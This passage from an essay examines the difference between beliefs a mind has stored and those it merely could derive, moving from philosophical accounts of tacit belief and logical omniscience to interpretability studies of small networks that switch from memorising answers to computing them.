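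Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that such cases seem to have no answer only because the descriptions leave out too much. A person can have stored something that they recognise but can't recall, or that affects some of their behaviour but not what they say. On this account, Ben had stored the fact about the bridge but failed to retrieve it while driving, whereas Ruth had never stored that the pharmacy would be shut. Schwitzgebel could point to a difference in their dispositions, since Ben will probably say "I knew that!" when he sees the bridge, and Ruth will say "I should have realised." But the difference in what they had stored would explain why they say different things, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think dispositionalists lack this kind of explanation.

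### What a finite person can be expected to infer

Ruth could avoid such mistakes by working out everything that follows from her beliefs, but this would be a bad policy. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argues that people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivial matters. Someone who believes p gains nothing from adding "p or q", "p or q or r" and so on. A person with only 1,000 beliefs who joined them with "and", at one combination a second for 16 hours a day, would need nearly nine days for the pairs and then almost eight years for the groups of three. Harman concludes that you don't have a reason to infer a proposition just because it follows from your beliefs. You also need some interest in whether it is true.

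This is advice about how to reason, so it doesn't settle what people believe, but it does make it likely that sensible people store few trivial consequences of their beliefs. Harman was willing to say that people implicitly believe what they can easily infer. These implicit beliefs add no clutter because people don't have to store them.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argues that to have beliefs, a person must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would serve her purposes. If someone never drew any conclusions from p, we would have little reason to say that she believed it. But nobody could make every valid inference. For example, testing by truth table whether a set of beliefs about 138 independent propositions is consistent might require checking 2^138 rows, or about 3.5 × 10^41. Even if each row took only as long as light takes to cross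 a proton, the whole table would take around 60 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe. Other methods are often much faster, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case.

Which inferences a person makes depends partly on memory. In one of Cherniak's examples, Smith knows that an open flame can ignite petrol and that his match has an open flame. He doesn't want to die, but he lights the match to look inside a petrol tank because he doesn't bring the two beliefs to mind together. The inference he misses could hardly be shorter, so a measure based only on proof length would rate it as almost effortless. For people, a measure of how hard a consequence is to derive must also include how hard it is to find the premises in memory. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, similarly lists working memory alongside time and deductive power among the limits that keep people from stating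 many consequences of their beliefs.

### Maps and sentences

How much a person has to infer also depends on whether they store information as sentences or in something like the cartographer's map. Suppose someone stores the sentences "Town A is 10 km from town B", "Town A is 8 km from town C" and "Town B is 9 km from town C". If she learns that A is really 30 km from B and changes only the first sentence, her beliefs describe an impossible arrangement, because the route from A to B through C is only 17 km long. On a map, she would have to move at least one of the towns, which would change other distances too. A map of 50 towns fixes 1,225 distances, and moving one town can change 49 of them.

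Speaking to Big Think, Dennett used a thought experiment to argue that the brain can't store beliefs like a library of sentences. In it, a surgeon gives an only child the belief that he has a brother in Leeds and changes nothing else. The patient has no name for this brother and no memories of him, and he still believes that his parents had one child. He may find himself saying that he has a brother, but it is doubtful whether he believes it.

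Thinking of beliefs as maps or pictures also makes tacit beliefs less puzzling. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* observes that in a picture of a red dog, the part that has the dog's shape is also the part that is red, whereas a sentence can mention the dog and leave out its colour. Similarly, a mental picture of an ordinary zebra shows it without an overcoat, even if the person has never thought about overcoats. A map saves much of the work of updating beliefs, but people still have to consult it to get an answer. The person picturing the zebra has to check the picture with overcoats in mind, and someone with a map of the solar system has to count the planets to work out that there are fewer than a thousand.

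Sentences are better than maps at leaving things open. "There are some lakes east of the mountain" doesn't specify the number or shape of the lakes, which are hard to leave off a map. Sentences can also express inconsistent beliefs that no single map could show. David Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. As Drayson explains, any two of these beliefs imply that the third is false. Under the test of swift derivation, Lewis could therefore count as believing that the street and the railway were not parallel, while also believing that they were.

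Lewis's own explanation was that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. If he never used all three beliefs together, we needn't say that he also believed what they jointly implied. Someone who favours maps can likewise suppose that people have several maps. Ben might have corrected one when he read the email and used another when he drove to work. This would also help explain why he didn't allow extra time, or notice that his new route would take him right past the dry cleaner's. But a change to one map can then leave the others as they were, so maps lose some of their advantage over sentences.

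### Finding out what someone believed

Suppose researchers want to know whether the tourist believed that there were fewer than a thousand planets before anyone asked her. Her saying "yes" doesn't help much, because the question may have led her to work it out. If they think of belief as storage, they could measure how long she takes to answer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum predict that someone who has stored only that there are eight planets will judge that there are eight faster than she judges that there are fewer than 127. If she lacks the concepts needed to understand that there are −i²e⁰√64 planets, a complicated way of writing eight, she won't be able to judge it until she has learned them. But response times are only useful for comparing similar cases because, as the password example shows, a stored belief that someone hasn't used for years can be slow to retrieve.

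Further evidence comes from a 1956 card-sorting experiment by Bruner and colleagues, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite. People were faster and made fewer mistakes when told to make a pile of spades and clubs than when told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although both piles contain the same cards. This is good evidence that people represent a task in a particular form, and that the form affects what they do. It is weaker evidence about how they store beliefs they haven't thought about for years.

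A defender of swift derivation can accept the tourist's quick answer as evidence of belief if she answered within a stated time limit and worked it out from what she already knew, not from information in the question. Applying Audi's distinction requires evidence from before the question, such as Paul's staying at home. Such evidence will rarely exist for zebras and overcoats, because hardly anyone has a reason to act on the matter. Dispositionalists need a wide sample of what someone does, says and feels, because sincere answers alone can be very misleading, as Juliet's would be.

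*Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (Dennett, 1975) describes a case in which even a lifetime of behaviour might not settle what someone believes. Sam, a respected art critic, praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Either he knows that they are poor and is being loyal, or love has blinded him to their faults. If he is being loyal, he will never admit it, so he will behave the same way in either case. A dispositionalist who includes private reactions could appeal to what Sam feels when he looks at the paintings, but an interpretationist may have to accept that there is no fact about which belief he has.

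Many people feel that there must be a fact about what Sam really believes, and that a brain scientist could in principle discover it. The scientist would learn how Sam's brain stores the beliefs he openly shows, and use this to read the one he hides. Dennett found the idea tempting but suspected that it was incoherent. Even if the method worked, the scientist would probably find nothing in Sam's brain about whether zebras wear overcoats. Sam could work out in a moment that they don't, and the scientist would have to decide whether that means he already believes it.

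## Reasoners modelled as believing every consequence

In the standard logic of belief, a reasoner believes everything that follows from what they believe, even consequences that take centuries to find. In 1644, Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 among the prime numbers. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it isn't prime, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole announced its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Suppose Nora accepts the axioms of arithmetic but has no opinion on whether 2^67 − 1 is prime. The axioms imply that it isn't, so according to the standard logic, she already believes that it isn't.

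*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes two idealisations. A logically omniscient person knows every necessary truth, and a deductively omniscient person knows everything that follows from her beliefs. Nora is neither logically nor deductively omniscient. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares several ways of modelling people like her. Like many other works, it uses "logical omniscience" for both idealisations.

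### Belief as ruling out worlds

Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 analysis of belief uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. His basic assumption, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, was that attributing an attitude to someone divides the possible worlds into those that accord with it and those that don't. On his analysis, a person believes a sentence if it is true in every world that accords with her beliefs.

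Ruth walked to the pharmacy on Monday, a public holiday. There are four kinds of possible world, since Monday may or may not be a holiday and the pharmacy may be open or shut. Ruth's belief that Monday is a holiday rules out the two kinds in which it isn't. Her belief that the pharmacy closes on holidays rules out the kind in which Monday is a holiday and the pharmacy is open. The pharmacy is shut in the only kind left, so in Hintikka's model Ruth believes that it will be shut, although she never put her two beliefs together.

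The general derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* uses a relation R that links each world to the worlds compatible with what the agent believes there. Bp, which means "the agent believes p", is true at a world w if and only if p is true at every world that R links to w.

1. Suppose that Bp and B(if p then q) are both true at w.
2. Let v be any world that R links to w. By the definition of B, both "p" and "if p then q" are true at v.
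3. If p is true at v, and "if p then q" is too, then q must be true at v.
4. Since v could have been any of the linked worlds, q is true at all of them, so Bq is true at w.

By the same reasoning, Nora believes the theorem, however long its proof is. The proof uses a finite number of axioms, and she believes all of them, so they are true at every world compatible with her beliefs. The theorem is true at every possible world where those axioms are true, so it is also true at every world compatible with her beliefs. Her beliefs therefore include everything in Cn(S), and the model does not use k.

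The four steps above assume nothing about R, so changing R doesn't avoid their conclusion. Some other principles do depend on R. For example, R must be transitive to guarantee that people who believe something also believe that they believe it, so a critic can reject this principle by dropping transitivity.

Mersenne is an even worse case than Nora, because he believed that 2^67 − 1 was prime. This is false in every possible world, so no world is compatible with everything he believed. Every sentence is then trivially true in all compatible worlds, because there are none, and so on this model Mersenne believes everything.

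Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, called the assumption of logical omniscience "obviously mistaken" but still defended possible worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi took the full set of consequences to represent what a person has committed herself to believing, and accepted that people usually fall short of this commitment. Levi's view describes Nora reasonably well, since accepting the axioms commits her to the theorem, but it doesn't give us a model of what she actually believes.

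### Stalnaker's defence

Robert Stalnaker thought much of the apparent problem came from misdescribing what people believe. On his view, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, so sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition. This view also helps describe beliefs that are acquired gradually. A small child may say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she understands what doctors are, and it is hard to say when she starts to believe it. Stalnaker could say that she gradually learns to rule out more of the possibilities in which her father isn't a doctor, and so half believes it for a while.

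The view has trouble with mathematical beliefs. True mathematical sentences are true in every possible world, so they all express the same proposition. Anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 therefore believes that the cosine of 0 is 1, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, seems absurd. Stalnaker's reply, which few philosophers have accepted, is that mathematical beliefs are about sentences. On his account, Nora believes the one necessary proposition, as everybody does, but she doesn't know that the sentence "2^67 − 1 is not prime" expresses a truth. She can be ignorant of this because the words could have meant something else.

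The reply works for some examples. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, imagines walking around in a T-shirt, confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, and saying "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". These are the same temperature, so he just doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. But he thinks the hard cases are different. He once explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, or 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3, so the number and its digit sum leave the same remainder when divided by 3. She already knew everything he told her, including what the words meant.

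Moving Nora's ignorance from numbers to sentences does not by itself avoid omniscience, because the derivation also applies to beliefs about sentences. Suppose she knows what the numerals, the symbols and the word "prime" mean. Together, these facts about meaning settle that "2^67 − 1 is not prime" is true. The sentence is therefore true in every world compatible with what she knows about language, and she is again omniscient. To avoid this, Stalnaker also needed the idea that a person's beliefs can be in separate fragments, which Lewis used to explain his own inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street.

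### Changing the model

Levesque's logic of explicit and implicit belief keeps Hintikka's result for implicit belief, so Nora implicitly believes the theorem. For explicit belief, it replaces worlds with *situations*, in which a sentence can be neither true nor false, or both. If we extend this treatment to arithmetic, Nora can explicitly believe the axioms without explicitly believing the theorem, because in some situations compatible with her beliefs the axioms are true but the theorem is not.

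Levesque's account has trouble with easier inferences. Every situation that makes p true also makes "p or q" true, so anyone who explicitly believes p also explicitly believes all the disjunctions that follow from it, which could fill Chalmers's log. The account also has trouble with Ruth's case. She can believe that Monday is a holiday, and that if it is then the pharmacy is shut, without believing that the pharmacy is shut, but only if her beliefs allow a situation in which Monday both is and isn't a holiday. Nothing about her mistake suggests that she was entertaining a contradiction.

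The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept ordinary possible worlds and added a list of the sentences that the agent is "aware" of. For her to believe a sentence explicitly, it must be on her list and true in every world compatible with her beliefs. Someone who has never heard of Trujillo can then believe that snow is white without believing that either snow is white or Trujillo is in Peru. But Nora understands the theorem and may have spent an afternoon wondering about it, so she is aware of it in the ordinary sense. To model her correctly, we have to read "aware" differently. One reading that Fagin and Halpern allowed puts a sentence on the list if the agent can work out within a set time whether it is true. This brings back the limit k, but the model doesn't explain why she can work out one sentence in that time and not another. It also can't represent Mersenne's belief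 that the number was prime, because there is still no possible world in which that is true.

Impossible worlds can represent it. If we add "worlds" in which the laws of logic or arithmetic fail, one of them can make the axioms true and 2^67 − 1 prime. Nora hasn't ruled out all such worlds, and Mersenne had ruled out all the others. Schwarz objects that this misdescribes the mistake. Suppose he makes a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. He knew that his opponent's bishop could move where it did, how he would have to respond, and what his opponent could do next. He asks whether, in the impossible situation where his move was safe, the bishop would be stuck or its move would not be a threat. He didn't believe either was possible. He had all the information he needed but failed to use it.

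*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* reports that awareness, impossible worlds and two other approaches are equally expressive. The other two are the *syntactic* approach, which lists the sentences an agent knows, and *algorithmic knowledge*, which attributes to her whatever some procedure of hers computes. All four can describe any combination of knowledge and ignorance, so finding that one of them fits Nora is little evidence that it explains her. They also tend to rely on sentences, which possible worlds were supposed to make unnecessary. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's responses to the problem fail, and that correcting the faults in a third, by Max Cresswell, turns it into a model of knowledge based on sentences.

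### Access to different information at different times

A model that allows any combination is also too permissive. However little logic someone knows, it would be irrational for her to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, therefore look for a way to require people to respect obvious implications without requiring them to respect all the others. To respect an implication from A to B is to give B at least as much credence as A. The trouble is that a long proof can consist of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, each of which obviously implies the next. If c is a person's credence, respecting every step requires

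c(A₁) ≤ c(A₂) ≤ … ≤ c(Aₙ),

so she must give the last sentence at least as much credence as the first, even if nobody could see the connection without the proof.

Elga and Rayo avoid this by giving a reasoner more than one set of credences. For example, two people are trying to complete an English word that has four blanks followed by "MT". Both know that "dreamt" is a word and how to spell it, but only the first thinks of it. The second would have said "yes" at once if asked whether "dreamt" was a word ending in "mt". Elga and Rayo describe the second person with an *access table*, which has a row for each kind of circumstance and a coherent set of credences in each row. Her credence that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling is high in the row for working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind, and low in the row for working on the puzzle without it in mind. She acts on whichever row fits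 her circumstances.

On this account, a logically competent person respects the obvious implications among the sentences she is attending to. Her table can therefore contain each step of a proof without any single row containing the whole proof. Gottlob Frege, for instance, understood the logical system he had invented but didn't realise it led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell told him in a letter. Similarly, Nora could grasp every step in multiplying Cole's two factors yet have no opinion about 2^67 − 1, because she has never attended to those steps together.

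The model also includes thinking, which Hintikka's leaves out. When someone attends to new sentences, whatever is obvious about them becomes available in every row of her table. In one example, Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a long sentence about the weather is true. The bet looks worth taking if he gives the sentence more than a 5% chance. But he works through its parts one at a time and finds that it requires the weather to be both sunny and windy and also not both, so he declines. The detailed version of the theory covers only "and", "or" and "not", and would need extending to cover Nora's arithmetic.

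Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds but still too crude. A chess player can often combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. People may also have information in a format that is hard to convert into the one they need. Elga and Rayo don't claim that the rows of an access table correspond to parts of the mind, so a table can record what Nora can do in each circumstance without settling which propositions she has stored.

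### Risk that adds up

Degrees of belief give a reason to doubt closure even for a reasoner without the limits of time and memory that Cherniak described.

If p implies q, then q is at least as probable as p, because q is true in every world where p is. Suppose we say that people believe whatever they give a probability of at least 0.9. A perfect reasoner who believes p will then also believe everything that p implies on its own. But she may not believe a conclusion that follows only from several of her beliefs together. If she gives each of ten independent premises a probability of 0.95, she gives their conjunction a probability of 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so she believes every premise but not the conjunction.

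If the premises are not independent, the probability that all ten are true could be as low as 0.50. Imagine 100 equally likely worlds, with each premise false in five of them. If no two premises are false in the same world, then 10 × 5 = 50 worlds contain a false premise, and all ten premises are true in the other 50. If the premises are all false in the same five worlds, the conjunction has a probability of 0.95. So a reader could not tell from a log that gave only a credence for each premise whether the system's credence in the conjunction was 0.50, 0.95 or something in between. Other conclusions from the ten premises can be more probable than the conjunction, since they might be true even if a premise is false.

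Believing each premise therefore need not support believing what they jointly imply, at least if belief is credence above some threshold. That assumption is controversial. Some people find it natural to say that a lottery ticket-holder doesn't believe her ticket will lose, even if her credence is 0.9999, but does believe, with less confidence, that her son is at school. But accepting both the threshold and closure causes a problem in a lottery of 10,000 tickets, one of which must win. The ticket-holder would believe of each ticket that it will lose, and would have to conclude that none will win.

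Using probabilities does not solve Nora's original problem, because in the standard theory logical truths have probability 1, and anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of the theorem. Elga and Rayo illustrate what is wrong with this using an example in which Moriarty threatens to explode a bomb unless Watson solves a very hard logic puzzle by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. According to the standard theory, he is already certain of the answer, so the slight effort of looking would be wasted.

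### The same beliefs on different grounds

A model that attributes every consequence to a believer also doesn't show which beliefs support which. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson's 1985 theory of belief revision represents a person's beliefs by a *belief set*, which contains everything that follows from its members. If it contains p, for example, it contains "p or q" for every q. An alternative is a *belief base*, which needn't contain its consequences. Its members are the beliefs that a person holds independently of any others. She still counts as believing what follows from them, but these further beliefs are "merely derived", and she loses them when she loses the beliefs that support them.

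In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, p is the proposition that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry, and q is the proposition that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe's belief base is {p, q}. Bob's is {p, p if and only if q}, so he believes Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy only because he believes she will do whatever her party does. Both bases are true in exactly the worlds where p and q are both true, so they have the same consequences.

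Abe and Bob now learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Each has to give up only p, since neither q nor "p if and only if q" implies p on its own. They then add not-p. Abe's base becomes {not-p, q}, so he still expects Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy. Bob's becomes {not-p, p if and only if q}, which implies that she won't. Before the news, the two men would have given the same answers to any question about whether these propositions were true, but now they disagree about her vote.

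Belief sets can accommodate the example only if we add rules for what to keep when Abe or Bob has to give something up. Abe's rule favours keeping q, and Bob's favours keeping "p if and only if q". In terms of worlds, they start with the same set but differ over which worlds outside it are the next most plausible. The belief set then no longer describes the whole belief state. Each rule also applies only to a particular belief set, so after one change we need to know which rules apply to the new set. *In defense of base contraction* (Hansson 1992) argues that belief bases handle repeated changes better.

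Belief sets can also bring back beliefs that have lost their support. Suppose you read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discover that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source tells you that she had a child. Under the 1985 theory, you must now believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. Your original belief set contained "if she had a child, she had a son" because you believed that she had a son, and it contained the same conditional about a daughter for the same reason. The theory requires you to keep as much as you can, so these conditionals survive when you stop believing that she had children, and learning that she had a child restores your belief in the son and the daughter. With a base containing only the two claims from the novel, you would give up both claims, and learning that she had a child would not restore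 them. The surviving conditionals resemble the disjunctions that the table network kept after losing the entry that had supported them.

A belief base, however, contains only the beliefs someone holds independently, which may not be all the beliefs they have stored. Bob might have worked out q last week and remembered it, but still be ready to drop it if the party changed its mind. He would then have stored q, but it wouldn't belong in his base because he doesn't hold it independently. The example of Abe and Bob shows that how a belief changes depends on its grounds, which are distinct from whether it is stored.

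### Whether omniscience removes the difference

The difference between believing q and believing things that imply q matters even to reasoners with unlimited logical ability. If Abe and Bob are perfect logicians who instantly draw every conclusion from their beliefs, they will give the same answers about p and q before the news, but they will still disagree about Ms Smith afterwards. The disagreement comes from the beliefs they reasoned from, so better logic would not remove it. An observer who was omniscient about Abe and Bob as well as about logic would predict it.

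The reply is stronger if we replace beliefs with degrees of belief. Suppose Abe and Bob each give p a probability of 0.95, and q the same. Abe treats p and q as independent, so he gives "p and q" a probability of 0.9025, and if he learned that p was false he would still give q 0.95. Bob is certain that p and q are both true or both false, so he gives "p and q" 0.95, and if he learned that p was false he would give q zero. Their credences now differ even before they learn anything new. If an ideal reasoner has a credence in every combination of propositions, those credences could determine how she would respond to any evidence she thought had some chance of occurring. Whether she had also stored q would then make no difference to her conclusions, and to that extent the reply is correct.

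It doesn't carry over to a Bob with ordinary abilities who has stored q. Like the table network, he may keep q after losing his only support for it, and go on saying that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy even though he lacks Abe's independent grounds. A language model could make the same mistake after someone changed a premise.

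## Small networks that store an answer or compute it

It is hard to tell whether a large language model has stored an answer or computes it each time. But researchers have trained much smaller networks on data they generated, and have watched some of them switch from storing answers to computing them.

### An addition table

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries in the addition table, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

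It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the unseen ones. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

By then the network was adding numbers by treating them as rotations. It turns a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and does the same with b. It then combines the two using a school formula,

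cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and the matching formula for the sine. An angle that goes past a full turn comes back to where it started, which is what addition modulo 113 requires. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score that depends on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

A single value of k does not reliably separate the right answer from wrong ones. With k = 14, the cosine is 1 for the right answer and 0.998 for an answer that is too big by 8, so the network could easily confuse them. With k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely adds up the scores for five values of k, called "key frequencies", and only the right answer scores highly on all five.

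To check that the network relied on these frequencies, the researchers removed them from its output, and the network then did no better than guessing. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, its predictions improved slightly.

They then repeated the removals on copies of the network saved during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network got better at the training sums even with the key frequencies removed, so it can't have been using them. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its ordinary performance hardly changed on either set of sums, but removing the key frequencies damaged its answers on the training sums more and more. It was gradually switching to computing sums it had already memorised. Over the next 4,600 passes, it lost what remained of the memorised answers, and its performance on unseen sums suddenly improved. The main cause seems to be weight decay, which constantly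 pushes the network towards smaller weights during training. Rotation needs less weight than memorising, and without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked.

So the network gave the same answers to the training sums after 1,400 passes as after 14,000, but it was much like the table network at first and the rule network later. The evidence for the early stage is less direct, because nobody found an entry for a particular sum. Instead, Nanda and colleagues reasoned that memorised answers would be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five would do little harm.

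Computation can also look spread out, though, if researchers analyse it with the wrong tool. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested that they had no tidy method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they turn multiplication into addition, and a suitable analysis shows only a few frequencies. For example, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so two of them can be multiplied by adding their exponents. The addition network's early failure on unseen sums is separate evidence that it had memorised the sums it was trained on.

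### Facts and their two-step consequences

A sum has no obvious counterpart to Pizarro, the shared item that connects two facts about Peru. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studies pairs of facts that do share an item, called the bridge entity. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964, with Michelle as the bridge entity.

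The actual facts were random. The main setting had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts in total. The researchers kept 5% of these *isolated*, meaning the network was trained on each fact by itself but never on a two-step consequence of it. For the other 38,000, they also trained the network on some of the consequences, about 274,000 in one run. They then tested it on the consequences they had left out.

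This network also grokked. After about 14,000 training steps, it had learned over 99% of its training data but could answer at most 9.2% of the new questions about the non-isolated facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all of them. But it never learned to combine the isolated facts, even after two million steps.

At first, the network mostly went straight from "Barack", "wife" and "born" to the answer it had memorised. Later it worked in two stages, with the lower layers using "Barack" and "wife" to find Michelle, and the upper layers using Michelle and "born" to find 1964. Memorising every answer required storing about 314,000 items. The two-stage method requires at most 80,000, because it stores each fact once in the lower layers and at most once more in the upper ones. Weight decay therefore favours the two-stage method, and networks switched to it sooner when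 training included more consequences per fact.

Wang and colleagues could read the bridge entity from the middle of the network throughout this change, even while the network was mostly answering from memory. This makes sense because the network processes "Barack" and "wife" before it reaches "born", when the input could still be either a single fact or a two-step question. It needs to compute "Michelle" at that point because that is the answer if the input is a single fact. To test whether the bridge entity affected the final answer, the researchers patched in activations from a question with a different first relation. Early on this rarely changed the answer, but it did so much more often as the network grokked.

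The two stages also explain the failure on isolated facts. The network stores "Michelle was born in 1964" in its upper layers only if training includes questions that use it as the second step. An isolated fact is stored only in the lower layers, which the network has already passed by the time it has found Michelle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, confirmed that the second step is the problem, since their networks could use an isolated fact as the first step but not as the second.

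This difficulty doesn't arise when a network compares two ages. Wang and colleagues trained another network on facts about the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and on comparisons between them. It learned to compare even entities whose ages were isolated facts. The network can look up each age without first finding the other, so its lower layers can retrieve both at once and its upper layers can compare them without needing a second copy of either fact.

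Composition can also work if the two halves of the network share their weights, because a fact stored in one half is then available in the other. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the network slowly learned to combine isolated facts. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got an ordinary network to do so by changing only the training data. They showed it every fact a second time, after a placeholder that moved the fact to where the second step of a question would be. This worked only if they repeated the non-isolated facts in this way too and kept two-step examples in the training data. The architecture therefore doesn't make the failure unavoidable. But they judged success by accuracy, which doesn't show whether the network reached its answers through the bridge.

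### Recalling both facts without combining them

These experiments trained networks to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, compared the two kinds of training. They invented two separate worlds, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The networks learned the facts of both worlds, plus 10,000 two-step sentences about the first world only. Two-step questions about the second world therefore had bridge entities that had never been a bridge in training.

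Three existing designs answered at most 1.2% of these questions, however the researchers trained them. The first was an ordinary eight-layer network. The second was a *looped* network, which runs the same four layers twice. The third, DiscoLoop, is a looped network that also feeds its predictions from the first loop into the second. Zhang and Chen then built Baton, a family of looped networks that turn the bridge found in the first loop back into the form of an input word before the second loop uses it. Two of the three Baton versions answered almost every question about the second world when trained only on answers.

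Zhang and Chen suggest that three conditions have to hold:

- Both steps use the computation that recalls single facts. The eight-layer network can't meet this condition, because its later layers have different weights from its earlier ones.
- The bridge reaches the second step in the form in which names normally enter the network. In the plain looped network, it arrives in a different internal form.
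- The second loop can't simply copy an answer from the first, as it can in DiscoLoop.

They based these conditions partly on which designs had failed, so it isn't surprising that the conditions fit those failures. A better test is a prediction they made beforehand. They changed a successful Baton network so that it passed on the bridge in its internal form instead of as a word. The changed network still found the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions about the second world, but it answered at most about 3% of them correctly.

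They also tested whether DiscoLoop was copying, by swapping items between its two loops. When they swapped the bridge for another entity, at most 1% of the final answers changed to fit the new bridge. When they swapped the answer from the first loop for a wrong one, the network gave the wrong one at least 99% of the time. They then retrained DiscoLoop so that it couldn't copy, and swapping the bridge now changed the answer to fit in 94% of cases in one run and 99% in another. (DiscoLoop's developers report that the original design does combine such facts in their own experiments, and Zhang and Chen don't know what explains the difference.)

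Training on every token made the ability unstable. The Baton version that did best under this training reached an average peak of 78% on the second world, then fell to 49% by the end. In 18 runs, some with modified training targets, the networks could still answer every question about a single fact in the second world at the end of training, so they had not lost the facts. In 17 of those runs, they also found the right bridge for at least 86% of the two-step questions. Supplying the correct bridge by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the drop came from the second step.

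One cause of the decline seems to be a prediction unrelated to the answer. Because the network is trained on every token, it also learns to predict which relation follows "Barack's wife's", such as "birthplace" or "employer". Zhang and Chen replaced the training targets with idealised ones that treat all entities alike. The decline still occurred, but it disappeared when they also left out this prediction. With ordinary targets, leaving it out only delayed the decline. How the prediction damages the second step remains unknown.

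These networks kept the same stored facts about the second world and had the same k, one forward pass, but many consequences that had been derivable became merely implied. What a network can derive therefore depends on which facts it has stored, how much computation is available to it, and whether it can use those facts where the computation requires them.

### Signs of storage and computation

The experiments suggest four ways to find out whether a network has stored an answer or computes it.

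| Test | If the network has stored the answer | If the network computes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove something the computation needs, such as the key frequencies | The answer survives | The answer is lost |
| Swap the intermediate item for another | The answer stays the same | The answer changes to fit the new item |
| Look for the intermediate item | It may or may not be there | It is there in some form |
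| Ask about new combinations | The network usually fails | The network succeeds if it can use the facts where it needs them |

Swapping is the most informative of these because it should produce a particular new answer, which a network that was merely disrupted would be unlikely to give. Finding an intermediate item is weak evidence, since Wang and colleagues found one while the network was still answering from memory. Failing to find one may only mean that researchers looked in the wrong place or for the wrong form.

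A network's performance on new combinations doesn't always show whether it stores answers or computes them. The altered Baton network answered over 90% of new questions about the first world and almost none about the second, so its failure on the second doesn't show that it had memorised its answers about the first. Success doesn't always show that a network computes the answer when asked, either. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues left the ages and other attributes of some entities out of the training data, but included comparisons between them and entities whose attributes were given. If Ann is older than everyone aged 11 and younger than everyone aged 13, she must be 12. Asked for the withheld values directly, the network got most of them right, and it seemed to retrieve them the same way it retrieved values from its training data. So it had apparently stored propositions that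 no training sentence stated, whereas the addition network ended up computing sums it had seen thousands of times.

### Networks that do some of both

For much of its training, the addition network used memory and rotation together. Suppose its memory puts the right answer to a sum 6 points ahead of the nearest rival, and rotation adds another 4. The right answer then leads by 10. It still leads by 4 if we remove the memorised part, and by 6 if we remove the rotation. Each removal alone would suggest that the answer doesn't depend on the part removed. We have to remove both to see that it depends on having at least one of them.

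Measuring how much each contributes is more informative. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) measure rotation's contribution by isolating the part of the network's output that lies along the key frequencies. They suggest that memorising and generalising circuits are the only kinds that matter much for performance in modular addition. If so, we could describe an answer as, say, 60% stored and 40% computed.

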